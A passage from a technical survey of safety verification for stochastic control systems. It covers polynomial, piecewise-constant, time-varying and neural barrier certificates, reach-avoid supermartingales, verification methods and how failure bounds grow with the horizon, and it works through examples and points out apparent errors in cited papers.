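Mazouz and colleagues replace the network's output on each cell of the safe set with a new variable y, because the network is not a polynomial. This variable can take any value between the lower and upper bounds of the linear relaxation. The barrier's expected next value, E[B(y + w)], is then a polynomial in y because the moments of a Gaussian are known constants, as in E[(y + w)²] = y² + σ². Each cell adds one constraint in x and y, and the program minimises η + βN over the coefficients of B. B cannot be linear because a linear function that is non-negative everywhere is constant.

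If the bound is too weak, an algorithm adjusts the control input while changing the system's behavior as little as possible. For a required safety probability δ, it makes no adjustment in cells where B grows by at most (1 − δ − η)/N. In each remaining cell, a linear program chooses a constant input that moves the noise-free next state towards the minimum of B, and the algorithm then recomputes the growth with that input.

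All the barriers in their tests have degree 4. These are the results with linear relaxation and the finest partition for each network:

| Model | Dimensions | Layers × neurons | Cells | β | Safety probability (minutes) | With added control (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 × 64 | 480 | 0.005 | 0.995 (0.4) | not needed |
| Pendulum | 2 | 5 × 64 | 1,920 | 0.458 | 0.492 (6) | 0.951 (5) |
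| Pole on a cart | 4 | 2 × 128 | 3,840 | 0.666 | 0.331 (225) | 0.997 (160) |
| Husky robot | 4 | 2 × 256 | 4,800 | 0.415 | 0.384 (400) | 0.951 (275) |
| Husky robot | 5 | 1 × 512 | 1,728 | 1.00 | 0 (171) | 0.951 (161) |
| Acrobot (double pendulum) | 6 | 1 × 512 | 288 | 0.863 | 0.088 (26) | 0.951 (12) |

These probabilities match the formula 1 − (η + βN) only when N = 1, so they cover a single step. Without added control, the bound for even the best pendulum model falls by another 0.005 per step and is useless after 200 steps. The other five models have no useful bound beyond two steps.

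With added control, β is 10⁻⁶ in every row where control was needed, so 100 steps would add only 0.0001 to the bound on the failure probability. The same round value for such different networks suggests that the program sets a minimum for β.

Linear relaxation improves the safety probability. For the one-layer pendulum with 480 cells, replacing the linear functions with constant intervals lowers it from 0.995 to 0.854. A finer partition also reduces the share of cells that need control. For the two-layer pendulum, that share falls from 100% with 120 cells to about 24% with 480.

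The argument for the choice of input has two flaws. The linear program, as printed, optimises over the state within the cell as well as the input, so it finds an input that suits the most favourable state. The proof also assumes that every sum-of-squares polynomial is convex, but (x² − 1)² is a counterexample. These flaws can lead to a poor input, but the final bound remains sound as long as the recomputed growth covers the whole cell.

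### Piecewise-constant barriers

Polynomials work poorly when the safe set has an irregular shape. *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a function B that has a constant value bᵢ on each cell i and the value 1 outside the safe set. The expected next value of B from a state in cell i is then the sum of the constants bⱼ, each weighted by the probability of moving to cell j, plus the probability of leaving the safe set. The growth condition must hold for every distribution within the lower and upper bounds on the transition probabilities, which are the same intervals as in an interval Markov chain.

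The constants bⱼ multiply unknown probabilities, so the direct formulation is not linear. But for fixed constants, the worst distribution solves a linear program. Replacing that program with its dual turns the search into one large linear program with the same optimum, though the computation needed to solve it grows as the sixth power of the number of cells. Another exact algorithm needs less computation. It alternates between finding the best constants for a finite list of distributions and adding the worst distribution for those constants to the list. Gradient descent needs less memory but requires tuning.

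Mazouz and colleagues compare three barriers on a two-dimensional linear system with a non-convex safe set and a ten-step horizon. A polynomial barrier of degree 30 gives a lower bound of only 0.075 on the safety probability and takes 197 seconds to compute. A neural network barrier gives a bound of 0.93 but takes an hour, while the piecewise-constant barrier gives the same bound in 69 seconds. They also prove that, as the cells shrink, the best piecewise-constant barrier gives a bound at least as good as that of any continuous barrier.

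If the intervals are already available, robust value iteration never gives a looser bound than such a barrier, because by induction its bound for cell i after k steps is at most bᵢ + kβ. In the running example with three cells, the best constants are 0 for the centre and 0.11 for the outer cells, with β = 0.018. The barrier's ten-step bound is 0.18, compared with 0.098 from value iteration. However, the barrier certifies every horizon with one list of constants and one β, which are easy to recheck. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* adds a choice of control input in each cell, so one calculation can produce both a barrier and a controller.

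### Time-varying certificates

A single barrier has to serve both when 20 steps remain and when one remains, although the risk is very different. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles*, use a separate function B(x, i) for each number i of remaining steps. The growth condition links neighbouring functions:

E[B(F(x) + w, i − 1)] ≤ B(x, i) + βᵢ for every x in S.

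If B(x, N) ≤ η at the start, the failure probability is at most η + β₁ + … + β_N. The exact probabilities p(i, x) satisfy the inequalities with every βᵢ equal to 0, so these conditions need not make the bound loose. The only obstacle is that the theorem requires continuous functions, and p(i, x) jumps at the boundary of S.

For polynomial dynamics, sum-of-squares programming finds all the functions together. The extra freedom allows much lower degrees, as these proven safety probabilities show:

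| System | Dimensions | Steps | One polynomial | One polynomial per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear | 1 | 15 | degree 30: 0.85 (147 s) | degree 4: 0.96 (0.3 s) |
| Unstable linear | 2 | 20 | degree 24: 0.19 (185 s) | degree 6: 0.89 (24 s) |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 15 | degree 10: 0.13 (8 s) | degree 4: 0.99 (6 s) |
| Dubins car | 4 | 10 | degree 6: 0.12 (743 s) | degree 4: 0.87 (802 s) |
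| Quadrotor, moving obstacle | 4 | 10 | degree 6: 0.21 (912 s) | degree 4: 0.92 (903 s) |

Some of these figures conflict with the listed settings. The one-dimensional system multiplies the state by 1.05 at each step, starts within 0.1 of zero and must stay within 1 of zero. If its listed noise parameter of 0.01 is a variance, a trajectory from the worst starting point has a 0.10 probability of being outside the safe range at step 15 alone, so a safety probability of 0.96 is impossible. A safety probability of 0.96 is possible if 0.01 is the standard deviation.

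That reading does not explain the oscillator's safety probability of 0.99. The starting set contains the point (5, 5), which the noise-free dynamics send to (5.5, −7.5), well outside the listed region of ±7, so the safety probability from that point is practically zero. The sets may be misprinted, but until someone resolves this, the table is better evidence about speed and degree than about safety.

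The method can handle moving obstacles because the unsafe set can differ at each step. With a single barrier, the obstacle's position must be added to the state, which raises the dimension. However, the printed theorem uses the same index for the number of steps left and the time step of the obstacle's position, so the obstacles would move backwards. Using the obstacle's position at time N − i, where i is the number of steps left, corrects this and makes the induction work.

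### Reaching a target as well

A reach-avoid probability is the chance of reaching a target set without first entering an unsafe state. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, bound it from below with functions that are at most about 1 on the target, close to 0 on unsafe states and large on the initial states. Over N steps, using a separate function for each step takes up to (N + 1)³ times as much computation as using a single function of the same degree. Using lower-degree functions offsets much of this increase. For a three-dimensional aircraft model over 30 steps, a single polynomial of degree 24, with 2,925 coefficients, gives a lower bound of 0.70 in 406 seconds. Using a degree-6 polynomial for each step, with 84 coefficients each, raises the bound to 0.99 but takes 1,124 seconds.

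The finite-horizon theorem for a single function is wrong as printed. A counterexample is a system that starts outside the target and never moves, with a function equal to 1 at the start and on the target and 0 on unsafe states. The function meets every listed condition, so the theorem would wrongly imply that the system reaches the target with probability 1. The time-varying theorem rules this out by requiring the function for zero remaining steps to be small everywhere outside the target.

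Gaussian noise causes another problem because it can move the state arbitrarily far. The function must stay small on all unsafe states, but a non-negative polynomial that stays bounded outside a bounded region is constant. The one-dimensional tests therefore use bounded unsafe intervals such as [3, 3.3], and the proof doesn't cover jumps beyond them. Barriers that give an upper bound on the probability of failure don't have this problem, because they can grow without limit on unsafe states.

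### Sufficient and necessary conditions

A sufficient condition guarantees the bound whenever a suitable function exists. If the condition is also necessary, a function exists whenever the claim is true. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, compare conditions for proving that a reach-avoid probability is at least p, with no time limit:

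| Condition | Also necessary? | Convex search? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety barrier, plus a second function whose expected value falls by a fixed amount until the target | No | Yes |
| One function whose expected value never falls before the target | Yes, if almost no run stays forever in the safe set without reaching the target | Yes |
| Additive supermartingale, which falls by a fixed amount | No | No |
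| Multiplicative supermartingale, which falls by a fixed factor | No | No |
| One function with a discount factor below 1 | Yes, for a single start and p strictly below the true probability | Only with the factor fixed |
| Two functions derived from an exact equation for the probability | Yes, under the same assumptions | Yes |

The safety barrier in the first row must prove a positive probability of staying safe forever. With Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set, that probability is zero, so the condition cannot prove safety even if the system usually reaches its target before leaving the safe set. The two supermartingale conditions require a set that the state can never leave, whatever the noise, and under additive Gaussian noise only the whole space is such a set.

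These differences can affect whether a computation finds a certificate. In a two-dimensional example with bounded noise, p = 0.5 and degree-10 polynomials, Cao and colleagues found certificates for the last two conditions in the table but none for the first.

*Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves that a polynomial barrier exists whenever a continuous-time, finite-horizon safety claim holds with a strict margin. The theorem assumes that the noise acts in every direction and that the safe set has a sufficiently regular boundary. The barrier may still be hard to find, because the degree it needs may be too high for a sum-of-squares solver.

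## Checking the expected-decrease condition of neural certificates

A neural certificate is a barrier or supermartingale function that is itself a neural network. Unlike a low-degree polynomial, a network can stay near zero over most of an irregular safe set and rise steeply only at its edge, but proving that it satisfies the certificate conditions is harder than for a polynomial.

For a polynomial barrier, the expected value after one step is another polynomial, and a sum-of-squares program covers all states at once. A network with one hidden ReLU layer still has a formula for the expectation. If the next state is Gaussian, so is the input m + sZ of each neuron, where Z is a standard normal variable, and

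E[ReLU(m + sZ)] = mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s).

The inputs to a second hidden layer are no longer Gaussian, and from that layer on the expectation generally has no elementary formula. The condition must also hold at every state, but training removes violations only at the states it samples.

In the running example, a two-neuron barrier could be B(x) = ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(−x − 2), which is zero up to |x| = 2 and reaches 1 at |x| = 3. Its largest expected growth is 0.0042, at |x| = 2, so the ten-step failure bound is 0.042, compared with 0.00031 for the cosh barrier. A larger network could follow the cosh curve as closely as needed, but it would have more kinks to check.

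### Reaching a target before an unsafe state

Many neural certificates prove a reach-avoid probability p. Write λ = 1/(1 − p). The certificate V must be non-negative everywhere, at most 1 on the starting states and at least λ on the unsafe states. Outside the target, wherever V is below λ, it must also satisfy the expected-decrease condition

E[V(F(x) + w)] ≤ V(x) − ε for some fixed ε > 0.

The system then reaches the target before any unsafe state with probability at least p. To prove this, we stop each run when it enters the target or V reaches λ. V starts at 1 or less, falls by at least ε per step on average until the run stops, and cannot go below zero, so the expected number of steps is at most 1/ε and the run stops with probability 1. The stopped value of V is a non-negative supermartingale, so by Markov's inequality it ends at λ or above with probability at most 1/λ. All other runs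 reach the target. The bound does not depend on a time horizon because the claim covers each run only until it reaches the target.

We can apply this to the running example, with the loop starting at x = 2 and the target |x| ≤ 1. The function V(x) = |x|/2 is a two-neuron network, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its expected decrease is at least 0.208 outside the target, and V is at least 1.5 on unsafe states, which proves that the reach-avoid probability is at least 1/3. The true probability is about 0.99995.

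### The learner–verifier loop

Lechner, Žikelić, Chatterjee and Henzinger proposed neural supermartingales for stochastic control systems in 2021. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, describe that paper as the only earlier work on neural certificates for stochastic systems, and note that it proves stability with probability 1 instead of bounding a failure probability. The same group later extended the approach to reach-avoid probabilities. The loop works as follows:

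1. The learner samples states and adjusts the network by gradient descent until the conditions hold there. It estimates each expectation by averaging over noise draws.
2. The verifier lays a grid over the region where the decrease condition must hold and computes an upper bound on the expected next value at each grid point.
3. It accepts the certificate if the decrease at every grid point is large enough to cover the gaps between the points.
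4. Otherwise it returns the failing points to the learner as new training data, and the loop starts again.

A Lipschitz constant covers the gaps. If V and F have Lipschitz constants L_V and L_F, the same noise draw applied to two states x and y gives values of V that differ by at most L_V·L_F·|x − y|. The expected decrease therefore changes by at most L_V(1 + L_F)|x − y|. On a one-dimensional grid with spacing h, no state is farther than h/2 from a grid point, so the decrease at every grid point must exceed

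(h/2) · L_V · (1 + L_F).

For V = |x|/2 and L_F = 1, this is h/2. The smallest decrease is 0.208, so any spacing h below 0.416 is small enough, and checking ten grid points proves the claim for every state with 1 ≤ |x| ≤ 3.

### High thresholds and logarithmic certificates

A high threshold p requires a steep certificate, because V must rise from 1 at the starting state to 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe states. In the example, these states are one unit apart, so the slope of V must reach at least 99 for p = 0.99 and 9,999 for p = 0.9999. The expected decrease at the starting state cannot exceed 1, because V is at most 1 there and never negative. The grid must therefore become finer in proportion to 1/(1 − p).

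Badings and co-authors avoid this by letting the network represent the logarithm of the certificate. If V = exp(U), the condition becomes

ln E[exp(U(F(x) + w))] < U(x),

with a fixed margin. Moving x by a distance d changes U(F(x) + w) by at most L_U·L_F·d for every noise draw. The left side therefore changes by no more than that either, and the grid argument works as before with L_U in place of L_V. But U only has to climb by ln(1/(1 − p)), which is 4.6 for p = 0.99 and 9.2 for p = 0.9999.

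The example shows the gain with a network of the same size. Let U(x) = 3.5(|x| − 2), held constant beyond |x| = 3. Then V is 1 at the start and exp(3.5) ≈ 33 on the unsafe states, which proves that the system avoids the unsafe states with probability at least 0.97.

| Certificate | Proven probability | Steepest slope | Smallest decrease | Largest grid spacing | Grid points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
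| V = \|x\|/2 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 10 |
| V = exp(U), checked directly | 0.97 | 116 | 0.0054 | 0.000047 | 85,000 |
| V = exp(U), checked through U | 0.97 | 3.5 | 0.20 | 0.057 | 71 |

With the same number of points on each of four axes, the direct check would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ points and the logarithmic one about 25 million. Using a separate Lipschitz constant for each part of the state space would reduce the number of points in the direct check, since V is steep only near the unsafe states.

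### Bounding the expectation by noise cells

At each grid point the verifier still needs a proven upper bound on the expected next value. To get one, split the noise space into cells N₁, …, N_m with known probabilities P₁, …, P_m. On each cell V cannot exceed its largest value there, so

E[V(F(x) + w)] ≤ Σ Pⱼ · max V(F(x) + w), with each maximum over w in Nⱼ.

Interval propagation through the network gives an upper bound on each maximum. Abstractions of systems with non-additive noise use the same kind of partition to bound transition probabilities.

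At x = 2, the two-neuron barrier B, capped at 1, has a true expected next value of 0.0042. Noise cells of width 0.5 give an upper bound of 0.012, and cells of width 0.1 give 0.0055. For n-dimensional noise, dividing each axis into m intervals produces mⁿ cells for every state the verifier checks.

Mathiesen and colleagues reduce this overestimate by bounding the network on each cell with a linear function of the noise instead of a constant. Computing the expectation of a linear function over a cell requires only the cell's probability and the integral of the noise times its density over the cell, which for one Gaussian component between a and b is σ(φ(a/σ) − φ(b/σ)). In the example, linear bounds on cells of width 0.5 give the exact value because the kinks of the capped barrier fall on cell edges. The linear bounds hold for a whole box of states as well as a cell of noise, so the method needs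 neither grid points nor a Lipschitz constant.

### Noise without an upper limit

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so at least one cell of the noise partition is infinitely large, and an unbounded V has no finite maximum on that cell. Assuming noise with bounded support avoids this, but if the actual noise is Gaussian, the analyst must then account for the excluded tail probability at every step.

Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, write every random draw as a function of a variable r that is uniform on [0, 1]. For Gaussian noise, w = σΦ⁻¹(r). The new noise space is convenient to partition because it is bounded and cells of equal size have equal probability. But w still grows without bound in the last cell, as r approaches 1, so a verifier that works with cells also needs a bounded certificate.

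Capping the certificate bounds its value on the infinite cell. A barrier B can be replaced by min(B, 1), which still equals 1 on the unsafe states and has an expected next value no higher than that of B, so all four barrier conditions still hold. The infinite cell then adds at most its own probability to the expected value. For a reach-avoid certificate, the cap is λ.

Mathiesen and colleagues instead set the barrier to 0 outside a bounded region X that contains the safe set. This also keeps the barrier bounded, but it treats a jump straight out of X as safe. If X and the safe set are both [−3, 3], a function that is zero everywhere meets all their printed conditions and would prove that the running example never fails. Setting the barrier to 1 outside X repairs the proof and raises β by at most the chance of leaving X in one step. With X = [−4, 4], that chance is 3 × 10⁻⁵ at the edge of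 the safe set, so ignoring jumps out of X matters mainly when the claimed failure probability is very small.

### Training against the bounds

A network that satisfies the conditions at sampled points can still violate them between those points. Mathiesen and colleagues therefore train on small boxes around the sampled states. For each box, bound propagation gives the worst violation of the sign conditions, the largest starting value η and the largest expected growth β. The loss combines the violation with the failure bound η + βN. Training starts with all the weight on the failure bound and gradually shifts that weight to the violations, so that the final network is more likely to be valid.

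Training estimates the expectation by averaging over sampled noise. After training, branch and bound tries to prove each condition over the whole region, using the noise cells. It splits boxes along the dimension that loosens the bounds most and discards boxes that cannot affect the result. For example, when checking that B ≥ 1 on unsafe states, it discards a box if the lower bound on B there is above the upper bound on the minimum of B in some other box.

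All three tests use a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. The table compares its certified safety probabilities with those of sum-of-squares polynomials:

| System | Dimensions | Degree 4 | Degree 8 | Degree 13 | Degree 15 | Neural barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 0.691 | 0.975 | 0.9984 | 0.99976 | 0.99997 |
| Polynomial | 2 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.681 | no result | 0.992 |
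| Dubins car | 3 | no result | no result | no result | no result | 0.870 |

On the linear system, the network improves little on the polynomials and takes a few hours, while they take minutes. Its certified failure probability there is 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is small enough for the uncounted jumps out of X to matter. On the other two systems, the improvement is far larger than any plausible correction for these jumps.

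### Searching with a logical solver

Abate, Edwards and colleagues check their certificates using satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) rather than a grid. A tool called PSI derives a symbolic expression for the certificate's expected next value, and the SMT solver Z3 then searches for any real-valued state that violates a condition. If Z3 finds one, it is added to the training data. If Z3 proves that none exists, the certificate is valid everywhere.

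Their certificate must be at least 1 on the unsafe states and must never grow in expectation elsewhere. Its value at any state is then an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from there. For the running example that probability is 1, so no certificate of this kind can give a bound below 1 unless the model includes a step counter that stops the loop. Their test programs end or settle by themselves, and the ones printed in the paper use only coin flips for randomness. With Gaussian noise, the expected value of a ReLU network contains exponentials and the normal distribution function Φ, which are outside the polynomial arithmetic that Z3 decides.

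The table shows four of the 17 tests. The linear bounds come from an exact search over linear certificates, and the neural bounds are averages over up to ten runs.

| Program | Neurons | Linear bound | Neural bound | Seconds to learn | Seconds to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot beside a cliff (cliff_crossing) | 4 | 0.455 | 0.059 | 21 | 29 |
| Robot on a line (repulse100) | 3 | 0.099 | 0.027 | 6 | 4 |
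| Two-variable program (persist_2d) | 3 + 1 | none | 0.118 | 45 | 75 |
| Unreliable hardware (faulty_loop) | 1 | 0.0181 | 0.0184 | 4 | 3 |

The bound for the robot on a line is good only compared with the linear bound. The robot starts at position 10, moves back 2 or forward 1 with equal probability, and fails if it passes 100 before it falls below 0. The function gˣ⁻¹⁰¹, where g is the golden ratio 1.618, has the same expected value at every step because g/2 + 1/(2g²) = 1, so the failure probability is at most g⁻⁹¹, about 10⁻¹⁹. Three ReLU neurons cannot approximate an exponential over that range, and a logarithmic certificate would work far better.

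The listing for the hardware example probably contains a small error. On each pass, the program fails with probability 0.001 and otherwise advances a counter half of the time, stopping at 10. If the counter starts at 0, as printed, the true failure probability is 0.0198, which is above both bounds. If it starts at 1, the probability is 0.0178 and both bounds hold.

### Continuous time

In continuous time, a stochastic differential equation dx = f(x) dt + g(x) dW describes the loop, where f is the drift, with the controller included, and W is Brownian motion, which adds independent Gaussian noise over every interval. The infinitesimal generator replaces the one-step expectation. In one dimension it is

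GV(x) = f(x)V′(x) + ½g(x)²V″(x),

and over a short time dt the expected change of V is GV(x) dt. The verifier needs no integral over the noise and therefore no noise cells. Instead it has to bound the second derivative of the network, so ReLU networks are unsuitable and the certificates use smooth activations.

The second derivative can determine whether a certificate exists. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) gives the example dx = 0.4x dt + σx dW. Without noise the state grows exponentially, but for σ above √0.8 ≈ 0.89 the noise makes it shrink to zero. With σ = 1, V = x² fails the condition because GV = 1.8V, whereas V = |x|^0.1 has GV = −0.005V and so decreases in expectation everywhere except at zero.

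Their certificate V is at most α on the starting states and at least β on the unsafe ones, and GV is negative in between until the state reaches the target. These conditions prove that the reach-avoid probability is at least 1 − α/β. A second pair of levels inside the target similarly bounds the probability of staying there. The verifier divides the state space into boxes, bounds V and GV on each by interval propagation, and splits the boxes on which it cannot show that GV is negative. They report that it often has to split boxes because the bounds on GV are much looser than those on V.

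As printed, the algorithm checks GV only on boxes where V lies entirely between the two levels. A sound check must also include boxes that straddle a level, because they contain states where the decrease must hold. The printed generator omits mixed second derivatives, but this doesn't affect the two tests because the noise acts on each coordinate separately. Training for a pendulum with a neural controller needed about three verifications, which took 15 seconds each on average. Training for a two-dimensional geometric Brownian motion, in which the noise grows in proportion to the state, needed about eleven verifications of 21 seconds each.

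### Training with hard constraints

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, remove the separate verifier. They divide the domain into boxes and compute an upper bound on how far each box violates each condition. These bounds are differentiable in the network's weights, and their weighted sum is the loss. When the loss reaches zero, every condition holds on every box and the certificate is valid. Every few rounds, the algorithm splits the boxes with the largest violations and merges neighbours that satisfy the conditions by a margin.

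Their domain is bounded and its outer rim is unsafe. A continuous path must pass through this rim to leave the domain, so restricting the analysis to the domain misses no failures. In discrete time, a Gaussian jump could skip over the rim.

All the certificates in this table prove a reach-avoid probability of 0.95 for a given controller:

| System | Dimensions | Neustroev and colleagues: boxes | Seconds | Kong and colleagues: boxes | Seconds |
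|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 49,306 | 129 | 9,227 | 423 |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 2 | 92,911 | 54 | 607 | 14 |
| Same | 3 | out of memory | – | 7,319 | 640 |
| Same | 4 | – | – | 61,228 | 4,241 |
| Same | 5 | – | – | 342,208 | 114,282 |

Training against the bounds needs far fewer boxes, presumably because it favours networks that are easy to bound. Going from four dimensions to five still multiplies the time by 27, to about 32 hours. The same loss can train a controller together with its certificate. For a three-dimensional model of the XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft changing from near-hover to forward flight, this took almost 23 hours and 167,411 boxes.

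For higher dimensions, Kong and colleagues replace the boxes with randomly sampled states. They fix all layers of a trained network except the last, which makes the conditions at each sampled state linear in the remaining weights. A linear program then finds the weights that give the best probability bound. This takes 94 seconds with a million samples in ten dimensions. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, the conditions hold everywhere except on a set whose probability under the sampling distribution is at most 0.00013.

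That exception matters because the uncovered set can be wide despite its small volume. If the samples are uniform, it could be a cube with 0.00013 of the volume of a ten-dimensional domain and sides 41% as long as the domain's. The reported reach-avoid probability of 0.999994 is not a sound bound, because it follows only if the conditions also hold on the uncovered set.

### Certificates for infinite runs

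Some requirements concern an entire infinite run, such as visiting a charging station again and again. Omega-regular properties are a broad class of these requirements, and each can be written as a list of Streett pairs (A, B). A run satisfies a pair if visiting A infinitely often means it also visits B infinitely often. A Streett supermartingale, which proves that a run satisfies one pair, is a non-negative function W whose expected value falls by at least a fixed ε at states in A but not B and never rises at states outside both A and B.

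In the running example, let A be the whole line and B the interval [−1, 1]. The function W(x) = |x| falls by at least 0.41 in expectation outside B, so the loop's state returns to B infinitely often with probability 1, however large the noise occasionally gets.

*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) obtains such functions from reinforcement learning. A policy's value function V is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. If the reward is 1 in B and 0 elsewhere, V rises in expectation as the system approaches B, because the next reward is closer, and W = 1/(1 − γ) − V therefore falls in expectation. For general pairs, one version of the reward also includes states from which the run never again visits A or B. Another version penalises visits to A and does not require identifying those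 states, but it discounts future rewards only at states in A or B.

The theorem for the first version requires a uniform upper bound on the expected time to reach the rewarded states from A. The running example has no such bound, because the controller moves a distant state by at most 1 per step. Far from the interval, V is nearly flat and W does not fall by a fixed amount, even though |x| is a valid certificate. The experiments use a 20 × 20 grid world in which the agent slips sideways a third of the time. For each of eight specifications, the check accepted the certificate of a policy that satisfies the specification with probability 1 and rejected the certificate of a policy that does not. The paper leaves continuous states and neural value functions to later work.

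A certificate method is complete if every system with the property has a certificate of the required form. Streett supermartingales are not complete. As a counterexample, Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) describe a gambler who can borrow without limit and who plays a fair game while solvent but faces worse odds in debt. With probability 1, the gambler eventually stays in debt forever. But the expected time until the gambler first falls into debt is infinite, and it would have to be finite if a certificate fell by a fixed amount at every solvent step.

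Their remedy splits each property into two requirements, that the run enters certain regions with probability 1 and that it then remains safe there. They prove that suitable regions always exist, with no error if the property holds with probability 1 and with an arbitrarily small error otherwise. The split also works for continuous states, but the complete supermartingale certificates they build from it cover only countable state spaces, so the result does not apply to neural control loops with Gaussian noise.

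### Reading a certificate while the system runs

A certificate bounds the risk from every state, not just the initial ones, so a monitor can evaluate it during operation. For a barrier B with growth β, the probability of failing from state x within the remaining k steps is at most B(x) + βk. In the running example, the cosh barrier gives a bound of 0.0026 at x = 2 with five steps left, about eight times the bound at the start for the full ten-step run.

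An engineer can set an alarm level c at which a backup controller takes over. By the supermartingale inequality, the monitored bound reaches c with probability at most its initial value divided by c. For c = 0.01 and ten steps, the alarm goes off in at most 3.1% of runs. Each evaluation is a single pass through the certificate network and takes far less time than the original proof. The result is sound only if the monitor has the true state.

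## How failure bounds grow with the time horizon

A bound on the failure probability rises with the horizon partly because each extra step gives the system another chance to leave the safe set, which raises the true probability. The slack, or gap between the bound and the true probability, usually grows too, and much faster. In the running example, the true probability grows by about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per step, while the bound from the barrier x²/9 grows by 0.028, over 90,000 times as much. A better method can reduce the slack but not the growth in the true probability.

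### Why the loop always leaves in the end

Suppose that the safe set S is bounded and that the Gaussian noise acts in every direction. Pick any unit vector a, and a number R large enough that aᵀx lies between −R and R for every x in S. From a safe state x, the next value of aᵀx is Gaussian with some mean m and standard deviation s = √(aᵀΣa). The interval [−R, R] holds the most probability when m = 0, so the state leaves S in one step with probability at least

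q = 2Φ(−R/s),

whatever x is. The chance of surviving N steps is therefore at most (1 − q)^N, which tends to zero, so the state leaves S eventually with probability 1.

In the running example, R = 3 and s = 0.5, so q ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹. The controller affects only m, and q doesn't depend on m, so no controller can bring the failure rate below q. An ideal controller that sent the noise-free state to zero at every step would fail at exactly this rate, about once in 500 million steps. The example's controller fails about 150 times as often, or once in 3.3 million steps, which is roughly once in four days of operation at ten steps per second.

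### Infinite-horizon claims that survive

Early barrier certificates for stochastic systems bounded safety over an infinite horizon. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, say that later work moved to finite horizons because infinite-horizon safety is difficult to achieve in most practical systems. Some infinite-horizon claims still hold because, in those cases, an assumption of the exit argument fails.

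Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, consider continuous dynamics, a closed and bounded safe set, and noise that can come arbitrarily close to any value in a known bounded set. They prove that some state has a positive probability of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set, meaning a set that the state, once inside, cannot leave under any allowed noise value. This condition does not depend on how likely each noise value is.

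In the running example, the whole safe set is robustly invariant if the noise never exceeds 1 in size. If the noise can reach 1.001, no robust invariant set exists, and the state eventually leaves the safe set with probability 1. But above 2 the state can gain at most 0.001 per step, so climbing from 2 to 3 takes at least 1,000 consecutive draws that average more than 1. Raising the noise bound from 1 to 1.001 therefore reduces the probability of staying safe forever from 1 to 0, but hardly changes the failure probability over any realistic horizon.

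Wu and colleagues use the theorem to split the proof into two steps, first computing a robust invariant set and then using noise samples to bound the probability of reaching it safely within a finite time. The result holds with a stated confidence over the samples. It doesn't apply to Gaussian noise with its tails cut off, because the analyst still has to add the tail probability to the failure bound at every step.

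The exit argument also fails when the noise vanishes near a target, because the exit probability then has no positive lower bound. For example, if x(k+1) = x(k)(0.5 + w(k)) with the same noise as before, the expected value of x⁴ is multiplied by 0.625 at every step, so the barrier x⁴/81 has β = 0. From x = 1, the probability of ever leaving [−3, 3] is at most 1/81.

In an unbounded safe set, the state can keep moving away from the unsafe region. Suppose x(k+1) = x(k) − 1 + w(k), starting from 0, and only states above 3 are unsafe. The expected value of exp(8x) stays constant, so the probability of ever failing is at most exp(−24), or 4 × 10⁻¹¹. Gaussian noise can still push the state above 3 from any starting point, so the general result that Laurenti and Lahijanian state for unbounded noise needs a bounded safe set.

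Reach-avoid claims can still hold over an infinite horizon because the run stops at the target. In the running example, the horizon is formally infinite, but the certificate |x|/2 implies that a run from x = 2 takes less than five steps on average to reach the target |x| ≤ 1. The exit argument helps here because it guarantees that almost every run ends, which is the assumption behind the single-function condition that Cao and colleagues discuss.

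### What accumulates in each method

| Method | What accumulates | Growth with the horizon N |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the tails at a fixed level | Tail mass p | Np, as long as the reachable set stays in S |
| Additive barrier | Largest expected growth β | η + βN |
| Multiplicative barrier | The same β | 1 − (1 − η)(1 − β)^N |
| Interval Markov chain | A new worst case at every step | Approaches 1 geometrically in the long run |
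| Mixture, total variation | Rounding error | Linear |
| Mixture, Wasserstein | Rounding error, multiplied by L at each step | Levels off for L < 1, linear for L = 1, exponential for L > 1 |
| ProbStars, exact | Sets and variables | The bound doesn't loosen, but the work grows exponentially |
| ProbStars, filtered | Dropped probability | About linear |
| Probabilistic radius for a fixed δ | Spread of the noise, and smaller shares of δ | √Ψ(N) times a factor that grows like √log(N/δ) |

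The mixture rows describe the error in the state's distribution at a single time step. Summing over all N steps makes the bound grow faster. With L = 1, the Wasserstein error W grows linearly, so for a fixed margin r, the term W²/r² grows like N² and its sum grows like N³.

When an allowance δ is split over N steps, the truncation threshold rises only slowly with N. For δ = 0.001 and one-dimensional noise, the threshold is 3.29 standard deviations for one step, 3.89 for ten and 4.89 for a thousand. Truncation fails over long horizons because the worst-case path adds up noise at the threshold from every step. For the same noise radius, the worst-case distance is proportional to (1 − L^t)/(1 − L), and the probabilistic radius of Liu and colleagues is proportional to √Ψ(t). For contracting loops both level off, and the ratio of the worst-case limit to the probabilistic one is √((1 + L)/(1 −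 L)), which is 1.7 for L = 0.5 and 14 for L = 0.99.

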